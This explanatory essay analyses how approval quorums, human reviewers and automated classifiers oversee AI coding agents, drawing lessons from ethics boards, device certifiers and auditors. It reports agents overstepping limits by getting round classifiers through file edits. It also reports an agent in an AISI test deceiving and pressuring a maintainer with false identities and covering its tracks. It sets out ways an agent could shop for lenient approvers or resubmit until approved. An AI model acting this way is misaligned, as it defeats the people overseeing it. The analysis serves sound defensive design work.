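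Part of the failure came from actions the classifier never checked. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, on the reasoning that developers can review such edits later. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits of this kind. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, the agent often got the same effect by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

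The 81% and Anthropic's 11% can both be right because the tests measured different things. A clearly dangerous command is easy to recognise, whereas deleting one software branch too many looks like deleting the right one. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the stress test, auto mode missed 94% of unauthorized actions when the request concerned a single object and 78% when it covered the broadest set. Anthropic had described the same weakness. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the classifier missed 17%, and in most of the misses the company examined, it detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic also strengthened auto mode between the April stress test and the August article. Ji and colleagues did not report how human approvers would have done on the same tasks, so their result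 does not show that people are better.

Approvers also cannot always tell from a command alone that it will do harm. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. A separate file in the project determines what gets deleted, so the same command removes temporary files in one project and the source code and its entire history in another.

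Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way, using a different model as the classifier. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks. It fell to 6.9% when they used a check that first ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and gave the same model a report of what had changed. A stricter check was no substitute for the report, because it also blocked harmless commands. In a related test, the approving model blocked 61.8% of harmless commands that looked identical to the harmful ones when it had no report, compared with 1% when it had one.

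These results limit what extra approvers can do. Five engineers who see only the text of that build command all lack the same fact.

### What low detection rates do to a quorum

If each approver refuses 13.6% of dangerous commands and approvers err independently, the k-of-n formula gives the share of those commands that each rule would stop.

| Rule | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| One designated approver | 13.6% |
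| Both of two | 25% |
| All three | 35.5% |
| All 16 | 90% |
| Two of three | 5% |
| Three of five | 2% |
| Any one of three | 0.25% |

Even when every approver must agree before a command runs, it takes 16 approvers to match the automated check, which stops 89% of dangerous commands. If approval from any one of three people is enough, they stop only about one dangerous command in 400.

The three-of-five quorum, which did best in the earlier example with careful engineers, now stops fewer dangerous commands than one designated approver. A quorum that doesn't require unanimity helps when most approvers are reliable, because they can overrule an occasional mistake. Here most approvers miss the danger, so they overrule the few who notice it.

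A refusal from such an approver is much more informative than an approval. Suppose approvers also refuse 3% of harmless commands, roughly the rate at which Claude Code users refuse prompts of all kinds. An approval then multiplies the odds that a command is safe by only 1.12, while a refusal divides them by 4.5. In the earlier example, where 5% of requests are bad and a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, the company would need 15 approvals and no refusals before it should accept a request. Requiring all 16 approvers to agree would also block 39% of harmless commands.

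Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic even when a person is paired with a machine. Anthropic's testers stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Adding a tester's veto to auto mode would therefore have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, rather than to the 90.5% expected if their errors were independent. If people's errors overlap in the same way, the table overstates what two, three or 16 required approvers would catch.

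Giving one approver better information may work as well as adding a second approver. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, approvers with an ordinary prompt refused 45% of malicious requests, so two of them who both had to agree would stop 70% if they erred independently. One approver who also saw a summary of the consequences stopped 76%. Both options take about 33 seconds of people's time in total and pass similar shares of legitimate requests (84% and 86%). The comparison is rough because each version had only 20 people, but the 76% figure doesn't rely on the assumption that approvers err independently.

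### Habituation and the attention budget

*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Nearly every permission prompt is for a harmless action, so users learn to approve before reading, which Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*. Some then stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do the most damage. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience.

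User review also fails outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributed 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 of those cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. Some cases involved both.

Reviewers' behavior also appears to change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But the agents' code may have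 improved, which would justify some of the extra trust.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. The results suggest that practitioners' scrutiny also varies from one request to the next, depending on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and time pressure. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may reflect fatigue.

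Approvers' attention is therefore limited, and requiring several approvals per request uses it up faster. If five engineers share 200 requests a day, each answers 40 when one designated approver decides, but 120 when every request needs three approvals. If a working day resembles a session in Anthropic's experiment, the extra approvals would make the rule weaker. One fresh approver stops 17% of dangerous commands, but three who have each already answered 50 prompts stop only 14% between them, even if they err independently and any of them can veto the command.

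*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a single reviewer who becomes less reliable as approval requests increase. An automated guard scores 125 possible agent actions for risk and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. The model assumes that the reviewer is perfect up to some capacity, after which each further request lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending every action to the reviewer lets 57% of dangerous actions through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions lets 42% of dangerous ones through. An attacker can exploit the same effect by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. If the guard sends most routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success.

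Turan didn't test any human reviewers. The model's fatigue curve is an assumption, and Turan says the benefit of asking less often follows from it. The paper also reports only moderate agreement about which actions are risky, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But an AI model played all three labellers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict, so the figure is at best weak evidence of how much real approvers would disagree.

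Fatigue can't explain most of the failures in Anthropic's experiment, because the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough on its own. In a third group in Yan's experiment, an AI model handled the routine actions and people received 10 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no more than the group asked to approve every action. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, but the result suggests that a company should also change what it asks about. A plan for the whole task, which Claude Code users reject 39% of the time, is more promising to ask about than the fiftieth command in a session.

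A company can measure its own approvers instead of using Anthropic's figure. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends *habituation testing*, in which the company plants materially wrong but harmless proposals among the real ones and blocks them before they take effect. The share of planted proposals that approvers refuse is an estimate of their detection rate, which the company needs to choose a quorum. The same source suggests tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, since an approver who accepts everything within seconds isn't checking the proposals.

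## When the requester can choose an approver or ask again

An engineer who approves one bad request in ten is fairly reliable if the agent asks only once. But if the agent can submit a bad request to such engineers 50 times, and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one approval is 99.5%.

An agent can improve its chances of approval in three ways. It can find out which engineer is the most lenient and ask that person first. It can take a refused request to another engineer. Or it can reword the request, perhaps changing it slightly, and resubmit it to the engineer who refused it. A company that blocks only one of these may gain very little. For example, a ban on asking a second engineer doesn't stop an agent from asking the most lenient one first.

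### The arithmetic of asking again

Suppose one approver decides each attempt and approves a bad request with probability p. Making m independent attempts is then equivalent to asking m approvers once under any-one approval, so the same formula applies:

Chance of at least one approval = 1 − (1 − p)^m

If k approvers must all agree to the same attempt, and they err independently, the attempt succeeds with probability p^k. The formula becomes:

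Chance of at least one approval = 1 − (1 − p^k)^m

The table shows the results when p is 10%.

| Approvers who must all agree | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 50 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 41% | 99.5% | 7 |
| Two | 1% | 4.9% | 39% | 69 |
| Three | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 693 |

Each extra approval required means the agent needs about ten times as many attempts to get a bad request through. This slows an agent that asks repeatedly, but doesn't stop it, because each attempt takes so little effort. A quorum slows the agent less when it has more members than the number of approvals required. After 50 attempts, a bad request has a 98.6% chance of getting through a two-of-five quorum and a 35% chance of getting through a three-of-five quorum.

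These figures also assume that an approval counts only for the attempt it was given for. Suppose the company requires two particular engineers to agree but lets an approval stand while the agent keeps asking whoever refused. After 50 attempts, the chance that both have approved at some point is 99%, compared with 39% if they must approve the same attempt. Each new attempt should therefore cancel earlier approvals.

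An agent hardly needs to persist when approvers are lax. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of dangerous commands, and at that rate, repeating each refused request once would raise the share approved to 98%.

The formulas treat each attempt as independent, which overstates the danger when an engineer has a lasting reason to refuse. An engineer who knows that the database is live will still know it tomorrow. When the same bad requests fool several engineers, a quorum gives less protection, but asking repeatedly is also less useful. In the extreme case, 10% of bad requests fool every engineer and the other 90% fool nobody, so 50 attempts succeed no more often than one.

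Learning from refusals has the opposite effect. If an engineer refuses an agent's request because it doesn't mention a backup, the agent can mention one in the next request, whether or not the backup exists. Then p rises with each attempt, and the agent may succeed sooner than the formula predicts.

### Ethics boards and a device that did not exist

Medical research offers a direct test of letting requesters choose their approver. In the United States, a company that wants to test a device on people generally needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to participants. Some boards are independent businesses, and companies can choose among them.

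The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tried to get three independent boards to approve a bad study. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators invented a company, a researcher with a counterfeit medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They picked the three boards because the initial paperwork was lighter than elsewhere.

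One board asked for a simpler consent form, then approved the study unanimously and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely stated that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the device, and the board did not check this against the FDA's public database. The other two boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up. A member of one of these boards told them the study was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

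US rules require each board to have at least five members, so the approval came from a group. The other members can outvote one careless member, but voting helps little when the whole board is careless and the company can choose its board. Three boards are too few to show how common such leniency was, and boards that require little paperwork may also review less carefully. None of the three, including the strict boards, questioned the counterfeit licence.

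The investigators also set up a fake board that advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a study involving invasive surgery, and five others asked about its services. A requester who can create an approver doesn't need to look for a lenient one. Kutz points out that the fictitious device company could have had its study approved by its own fictitious board.

The board that approved the study was Coast IRB. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009), Coast agreed to review no new FDA-regulated studies and to let no new participants join existing ones. The FDA had no specific knowledge that any of the roughly 300 active studies Coast oversaw lacked adequate protection. The Scientist's *Troubled IRB closes shop* (2009) reports that Coast soon closed, after telling its staff that several key customers had left.

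### A fake hip and 70 certifiers

Makers of medical implants in Europe had a wider choice. An implant needed a certificate from a *notified body*, a private organisation that assesses devices under the supervision of a national authority. In a British parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (2013), the MP Andrew Miller said there were more than 70 of these bodies and that approval from any one of them let a manufacturer sell throughout the EU. This is any-one approval with a large pool of approvers. Even if each body passed only 1% of unsafe devices and erred independently, a manufacturer that could ask 70 of them would have about an even chance of getting an unsafe device approved.

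In 2012, the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph tested the system with an invented metal hip, modelled on one its maker had recalled. Mesh Medical Device News Desk, a small trade site, reports that the reporters visited 14 notified bodies and only four raised concerns. The reporters submitted a full application only in Slovakia, so the other ten bodies did not necessarily approve the hip. According to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*, Slovak and Czech bodies gave provisional approval.

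Some certifiers were competing for the manufacturer's business. Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, describes a sales pitch in Seoul in which the Korean partner of a Czech notified body effectively guaranteed access to the European market. If requesters pay their approvers and can go elsewhere, approvers have a reason to be more lenient, so shopping can raise p for everyone.

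Hungary disputed the accusation against its certifiers. According to its Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*, an official inquiry found that the certifiers had known about the risks and had issued no certificate, contract or offer.

Regulators responded by reducing the number of approvers. *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* credits the extra scrutiny with cutting the number of notified bodies from 75 to 58 over several years. Stricter rules followed, and only 11 bodies were authorized under them by February 2020. According to a proposal published by the Council of the EU, the low number of bodies led to bottlenecks, and limited capacity, stricter requirements and unprepared manufacturers put the supply of critical devices at risk. The number of authorized bodies has since risen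 to 51. Removing lenient approvers reduces false approvals, but good requests have to wait if too few approvers remain.

### Companies that change auditors

The two undercover tests showed that shopping could work, but not how often real requesters do it. Research on auditing comes closer to measuring that. Companies need an auditor's opinion on their accounts and can replace an auditor they expect to be critical. *Opinion shopping* means choosing an auditor to get a more favourable opinion.

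Opinion shopping is hard to measure because nobody sees the opinion a dismissed auditor would have given. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, developed a method using British data. It predicts how likely each company would be to get an unfavourable opinion from its existing auditor and from a new one, then checks whether companies tend to choose the auditor less likely to give one. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the method to US companies and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals from 1996 to 1998. These dismissals came later in the reporting period than others, which is consistent with companies acting once they could see a bad opinion coming. The 17% estimate depends on how well the model predicts opinions that auditors never actually gave.

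Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that companies in Spain got better audit opinions by switching firms. They found no evidence that companies did so by switching partners within a firm, whereas earlier research in China had found that switching partners worked.

Later US rules to make auditors more independent did not end opinion shopping. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* summarises a study of more than 11,000 distressed companies from 2004 to 2012 that linked the practice to lower audit quality and more reporting failures.

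### An AI agent that pressed for a yes

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that an agent under test had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the agent researched the project's maintainers and used false identities to press one of them to approve the code, much as invented users had earlier pressed the maintainer of the xz compression tool. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

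AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and no evidence of resulting harm. It cautions that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, because it saw few events and the conditions were very specific. It had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task seem impossible within the agent's limits, but agents overstepped in other runs where they had what they needed.

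When AISI published the report, it was also unsure at what point the agent understood that its actions were real, and how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. AISI's analysis up to then had found mixed evidence.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to describing the agents as rogue. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. This is a fair point about blame, but approvers still have reason to worry. The agent deceived a maintainer while pursuing its task, although nobody had told it to deceive one. An agent with an ordinary task could also come to treat an approver who refuses its request as an obstacle.

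Earlier experiments showed that a model can learn whom to target. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the 2% who were susceptible while behaving properly with everyone else. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o for flattering users, a related but milder problem, and said that training on user ratings may have contributed.

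### Binding refusals and the choice of approver

The simplest way to stop an agent from asking different people until one approves is to make a refusal bind the whole group. Once one engineer has refused the deletion, no other engineer may approve it. This works poorly if the agent still chooses whom to ask.

In the earlier group, four engineers each pass 1% of bad requests and the fifth passes half. The table shows how many bad requests get through if the agent knows which engineer is lenient and rewords each attempt well enough to get a fresh judgment.

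| | Agent picks the engineer | Company picks at random each time |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal is final | 50% | 10.8% |
| The agent may ask five times | 97% | 44% |

Either remedy alone still lets through roughly half of the bad requests, but together they reduce the share to 10.8%. Random assignment takes the choice of approver away from the requester. A fixed rota does too, as long as the requester can't wait for a lenient engineer's shift or name a substitute.

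The European Union adopted only part of this combination. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) replaced the rules in force at the time of the fake hip. Under Article 53, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, a manufacturer may still apply to a notified body of its choice, but may not apply to two at once for the same assessment. This ban slows the search for a lenient body, but a manufacturer can still start with the one it expects to be most lenient.

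A binding refusal also needs a definition of "the same request". If the refusal covers only the exact command, the agent can delete the database with a different one. In the stress test of Claude Code's auto mode, agents that lacked the usual tool often got the same effect by editing a file. The refusal should therefore cover the outcome, the loss of the production database, whatever method or account the agent uses. The agent in the AISI incident considered returning under a new identity, which would get around any rule that tied refusals to the requester's name.

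The people who run the approval system can undermine it as well. Two years before the GAO's test became public, an FDA audit of Coast examined a recruitment advertisement that the company's board had rejected three times. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB Receives FDA Warning Letter* reports that the chief executive then appointed a new board member and told him to review the advertisement alone. He approved it. The FDA found that he lacked the relevant experience, and its rules let only a board's chair assign such a review. The other board members the FDA interviewed did not know about the review, and the chief executive claimed not to know about the three rejections.

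### A shared record of past requests

At Coast, a record that everyone had to consult would have removed that excuse. More generally, a record helps the next approver judge the request. Suppose again that 5% of requests are bad and that each engineer approves 90% of good requests and 10% of bad ones. The chance that a request is bad rises from 5% to 32% after one refusal and to 81% after two. An engineer who doesn't know about the refusals will still treat it as 5%.

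The record can also make asking again less likely to work. If the first engineer had a 10% chance of approving a bad request, and each recorded refusal halved that chance for the next engineer, the agent's total chance of success would stay below 19%, however often it asked.

In 1998, US government inspectors said they had heard of "a few situations" in which researchers left one ethics board for another without telling the new board about the old one. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), the FDA asked for comments on whether to require researchers to disclose earlier reviews. It stressed that the inspectors saw nothing wrong with seeking a second review; they worried that the second board might not know about the first one's reservations.

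Supporters thought boards lacked useful information. In *Under scrutiny*, an article about the proposal, Helen Panageas of Winthrop-University Hospital argues that without it boards and investigators "are operating in a vacuum". Opponents said there was no evidence of a problem. Most of the 55 comments came from people with little or no first-hand knowledge of shopping, and many feared extra work and delay. In *Institutional Review Boards*, the FDA (2006) dropped the proposal, concluding that shopping either did not happen or was not serious enough to justify a rule.

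That conclusion rested on weak evidence, because few people can observe shopping when nobody has to disclose refusals. The GAO's test three years later showed that a company refused by two boards could have been approved by a third, though it did not show that real companies shopped. The same secrecy hid the practice in Europe. Miller complained to Parliament that when one certifier rejected a device and another accepted it, the refusal remained commercially confidential. His committee had called for a public record of every approach a manufacturer made to any certifier, according to the UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* (2012).

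A requester can easily evade a record that lists only refusals by withdrawing a request before the decision. The GAO's investigators withdrew their study from the two critical boards before any further review. Article 53 of the European regulation requires a notified body to tell the others when a manufacturer withdraws before a decision. An agent's record should likewise include requests that the agent cancelled and requests that nobody answered.

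People or programs other than the approvers can check for earlier refusals. Miller proposed that hospitals buying implants require bidders to disclose failed applications, and the health minister agreed that a buyer could ask for this. In the database case, the program that carries out the deletion could check for an unresolved refusal before it acts, so the safeguard would depend less on each engineer remembering to look.

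The strongest argument against a record is that an earlier verdict can influence people even when it is wrong. The FDA warned in 2002 that a poorly founded review might lead the next board to a "defensive" acceptance or rejection, especially if the first board belonged to a well-known institution. Engineers might also refuse a good request because a senior colleague already had. As a compromise, the second engineer could form a view first and then see the record before the decision becomes final.

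### Limits on resubmission

A ban on all resubmissions would stop the agent from fixing real problems. If an engineer refuses because there is no backup, the agent should be able to make one and ask again. Ethics boards, similarly, routinely approve studies once the researchers have made the changes the boards asked for.

A cap on attempts limits the chance that a bad request is approved after only cosmetic changes. If p, the chance that one approver accepts a bad request, is 10%, the request has a 19% chance of approval within two attempts and 27% within three. If two approvers must accept the same attempt, the chance within three attempts is only 3%. A company can therefore allow more revisions where it requires more approvals.

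The cap works better if the agent has to state what has changed since the refusal and send each new request to the engineer who refused. That engineer knows the objection and can check whether the agent has met it. Another engineer may see only a well-written request with an answer to every likely question.

The kind of evidence an approver demands also matters. The GAO's investigators gave up on the two strict boards because answering their questions would have taken expertise and long research. An AI agent can produce convincing technical text far more easily, so asking it for a fuller explanation is a weak check. Asking the agent to restore the backup on a separate machine, where the engineer can inspect it, is much better because it shows whether the backup works.

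### Appeals against a mistaken refusal

When refusals are binding, no other approver can overturn a mistaken one. An engineer who wrongly refuses 10% of good requests will block 95 of the 950 in the earlier example. If the company sends every request to all five engineers and makes any refusal binding, it is requiring unanimity and will block 41% of good requests.

Some evidence from auditing also suggests that requesters may sometimes look for another approver to get a more accurate judgment rather than to escape a correct one. *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality* examined US companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm from 2000 to 2015. Those that obtained better opinions tended to choose offices that raised fewer false alarms, and they reported higher-quality earnings than other companies.

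An appeal to a larger panel can let good requests through without allowing the agent to search for one lenient approver. Suppose a designated engineer refuses the deletion. The agent may appeal once to the other four engineers, and three of them must agree to overturn the refusal. The table compares this rule with the alternatives for 1,000 requests, again assuming that 50 are bad and that a false approval is 100 times as harmful as a false refusal. It also assumes that the agent contests every refusal and that the engineers err independently.

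| After the first engineer refuses | False approvals | False refusals | Total cost | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal is final | 5 | 95 | 595 | 1,000 |
| The agent may ask the others until one agrees | 20 | 0.01 | 2,048 | 1,260 |
| The agent may appeal to the other four, and three must agree | 5.2 | 5 | 522 | 1,560 |

The appeal reverses the refusal of 90 of the 95 good requests and adds only about 0.2 false approvals. Requiring three of the four to approve also makes sense because, counting the first refusal, a two-two split would mean three noes and two yeses.

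The panel's decision has to be final. A bad request has a 0.4% chance of winning one appeal, but a 17% chance of winning at least one if the agent can bring 50 independent appeals. The company should choose the panel, and its members should not have already judged the request.

An appeal doesn't catch bad requests that the first engineer approves, and these account for most of the remaining cost. Requiring three of five approvals from the start lowers the cost to 51 in the same example but takes about 3,300 reviews. A company could require three approvals only for irreversible actions and use one designated engineer with an appeal for the rest.

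If most approvers miss the danger, an appeal can be harmful. Suppose the first approver correctly refuses a dangerous command, and the four panel members are like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, each approving 86% of such commands. If they err independently, the panel would overturn 90% of those correct refusals. Even if all four had to agree, it would overturn 55%. Before such a panel votes, it should at least see why the first approver refused and have some way to check whether the objection is true.

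## Whether approvers judge independently

If engineers judge independently and each approves 10% of bad requests, two who must both agree would pass 1%, and three would pass 0.1%. *Independent Double Checks*, hospital guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, includes a similar calculation based on studies in which a second person caught up to 95% of medication errors. At that rate, a second check would reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%.

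Multiplying error rates works only if the engineers err independently. An engineer who approves 10% of all bad requests may approve half of those that a colleague has just approved, because whatever misled the colleague can mislead the engineer too.

### A floor that extra approvers cannot lower

In a simple model of shared failure, a share c of bad requests fools every approver. On all other bad requests the approvers err independently, and each passes a share q. If all n approvers must agree:

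Chance that a bad request passes = c + (1 − c) × q^n

Suppose c is 5% and q is about 5.3%, so one engineer passes 10% of bad requests overall. Two engineers would both pass 1% of bad requests if they judged independently, and three would all pass 0.1%. Here the rates are 5.3% and 5.0%. Adding more engineers makes almost no difference, since the rate can't fall below c.

For a quorum, the k-of-n formula takes the place of q^n. In both columns of this table, each engineer passes 10% of bad requests.

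| Rule | Bad requests that pass if errors are independent | Bad requests that pass if 5% fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One designated engineer | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 28% |
| Two of five | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Three of five | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5.0% |

When engineers make the same mistakes, the stricter rules lose most of their advantage. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, shared mistakes would raise the total cost of three-of-five approval from 51 to about 260. Any-one approval lets through fewer bad requests than it would if the engineers judged independently, because the agent has fewer separate chances of a mistaken yes.

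Once a company is near the floor, it gains more from lowering c than from adding engineers. If c falls to 2.5% and each engineer still passes 10% of bad requests overall, two engineers together pass 3.1%, a rate that no number of engineers could reach with c at 5%.

A company can estimate c by planting harmless test requests and having two engineers judge each one separately. Under the model, 1 − c equals the product of their refusal rates divided by the share of requests that both refuse. If each engineer refuses 90% of the planted requests and 81% are refused by both, c is zero. If 85.3% are refused by both, c is 5%.

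The same calculation works for a person paired with a machine. For Anthropic's testers and auto mode, it gives a c of about 7%, so roughly two-thirds of the commands that auto mode missed would have fooled any tester too.

Real requests don't divide so neatly into those that fool everyone and those that fool people at random. Suppose instead that a tenth of bad requests are confusing, and that each engineer approves 55% of these and 5% of the others. One engineer still approves 10% of bad requests overall, two both approve 3.3%, three all approve 1.7% and five all approve 0.5%. Extra approvers keep helping, but five approve about 500 times as many bad requests as we would expect from multiplying their individual 10% rates.

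### The same screen and the same training

ISMP Canada, a medication safety organisation, distinguishes *endogenous* errors, which arise in one person's mind, from *exogenous* errors, which arise from the task or the way it presents information. A slip in mental arithmetic is endogenous, and a second nurse will rarely make the same one. Both nurses will probably misread a poorly displayed decimal point, even if they check separately.

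An engineer who misreads a database name at the end of a long shift makes an endogenous error. If the agent's summary calls the live database a test copy, the error is exogenous, and all five engineers read the same wrong summary. Similarly, one confusing payment screen misled all three people who approved a mistaken Citibank payment in 2020.

Approvers can also miss errors because their form leaves out a question. ISMP cites a simulation in which nurses acting as second checkers used a checklist to look for errors. They caught 15% of wrong-patient errors when the checklist didn't include verifying the patient's identity, and 80% when it did. Adding that line would have helped more than adding nurses who used the first checklist.

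Shared training can have the same effect even when approvers look at different screens. If a company teaches all its engineers that a database with no recent changes is safe to delete, they will all approve the deletion of an archive that customers still read. Two copies of the same language model have even more training in common than two colleagues do. Even the different models in Li and Hai's committees made some of the same errors.

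Approvers may underestimate these causes. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) surveyed 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals for *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. They found that 70% thought most medication incidents came from individuals' lack of attention, and 86% thought a second person could catch one person's errors. Yet 45% agreed that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double-check. Schwappach and colleagues argue that faith in a second check rests on the idea of "duplicating human awareness", which overlooks the noise, interruptions and mental shortcuts that affect both people.

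A second check is less likely to fail for the same reasons as the first if it works differently. ISMP considers barcode scanning more reliable than a second nurse for confirming the right drug, dose and patient. But it thinks a second nurse at the bedside may be the best way to catch a wrongly programmed infusion pump.

### A colleague's yes

Approvers can also share a mistake because one passes it to the other. Hospital News (2006) reports that people are more likely to miss an error if they know the first person's result or do the check with that person. Researchers call a check *primed* when the first person gives the second person information that may influence the outcome. In ISMP's example, a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial, tells a colleague that this is 5 units of insulin, and asks the colleague to check it, so the colleague expects to see 5 units.

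Rank can strengthen the effect, because a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. Some nurses also trust the person whose work they are checking. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners thought a double-check had to be independent, and three-quarters preferred to do it together.

Suppose the second of two engineers follows a colleague's yes without thinking half the time, and otherwise judges the request independently. If each would pass 10% of bad requests alone, the second approves 55% of the bad requests the first has approved, so the pair passes 10% × 55%, or 5.5%. This is close to the 5.3% for two engineers with a misleading screen, although here the screen is accurate.

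### Expecting someone else to catch it

*Diffusion of responsibility* means that each person feels less responsible because others share the task. In a related effect, *social loafing*, people put in less effort when they work together. Both can weaken a check even if the approvers never see each other's verdicts, because knowing that somebody else will look is enough to cause them.

In the Swiss survey, 95% of nurses found it reassuring that a co-worker would check the dangerous drugs they prepared. Half said a double-check shares responsibility. Only 15% admitted they sometimes relied too much on the second person, but 30% said some colleagues did.

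A second approver adds no protection if both become careless enough. Suppose one engineer who takes full responsibility passes 10% of bad requests. Two engineers who err independently would together match that rate if each passed about 32%, and three would match it if each passed about 46%.

### Strategic voting under unanimity

An approver may also reason their way to a yes despite private doubts. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) studied juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the outcome only if every other juror votes guilty. In that case the others have presumably seen evidence of guilt, so a juror with mild doubts may conclude that the defendant is guilty after all. When every juror reasons like this, a guilty vote carries less information, and the jury can convict innocent people it would have acquitted if each juror had voted on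 their own evidence alone.

The same reasoning applies to engineers under an all-five rule. Suppose each engineer judges 90% of both good and bad requests correctly, and β, the ratio that combines the share of bad requests with the costs of the two errors, is still 5.3. An engineer who thinks a request is bad considers the case where the other four approve it. Four sincere approvals multiply the odds that the request is good by 9⁴, or 6,561. The engineer's own doubt divides this by nine, leaving 729, which is far above the 5.3 needed to justify approval, so the engineer should approve.

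But this holds only while the others vote sincerely, because four approvals from people who approve everything mean nothing. The model settles where each doubting engineer approves with some probability s that makes approving and refusing equally good. An engineer then approves good requests at a rate of 0.9 + 0.1s and bad ones at a rate of 0.1 + 0.9s, and s satisfies:

((0.9 + 0.1s) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9s))^(n − 1) = 9β

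With five engineers, s is 28%. The table compares sincere voting with this strategic voting when everyone must agree.

| Approvers | Bad requests passed, sincere | Bad requests passed, strategic | Good requests passed, sincere | Good requests passed, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.23% | 73% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.55% | 59% | 69% |
| 10 | Almost none | 0.90% | 35% | 65% |
| 20 | Almost none | 1.1% | 12% | 63% |

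Under strategic voting, going from three approvers to 20 makes both errors more common. Feddersen and Pesendorfer likewise found that a larger unanimous jury could be more likely to convict an innocent person. The unanimity rule causes this problem, even though the engineers are acting in the company's interest. With five approvers, their strategic votes lower the total loss from errors because they block fewer good requests. When approval takes three votes out of five, an engineer's vote matters only if the other four split evenly, so the engineer has no reason to vote against their own judgment. That rule passes 0.86% of bad requests and 99.1% of good ones.

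An engineer who thinks "if the other four saw no problem, I must be missing something" is reasoning in much the same way as someone who solves an equation, though few engineers will do that before approving an action.

Laboratory experiments confirm that people do this. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, put people in groups of three or six, under majority or unanimity rules, with or without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries and a stricter standard of doubt, describes a growing literature that finds strategic voting, but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. So the table's strategic columns probably overstate false approvals.

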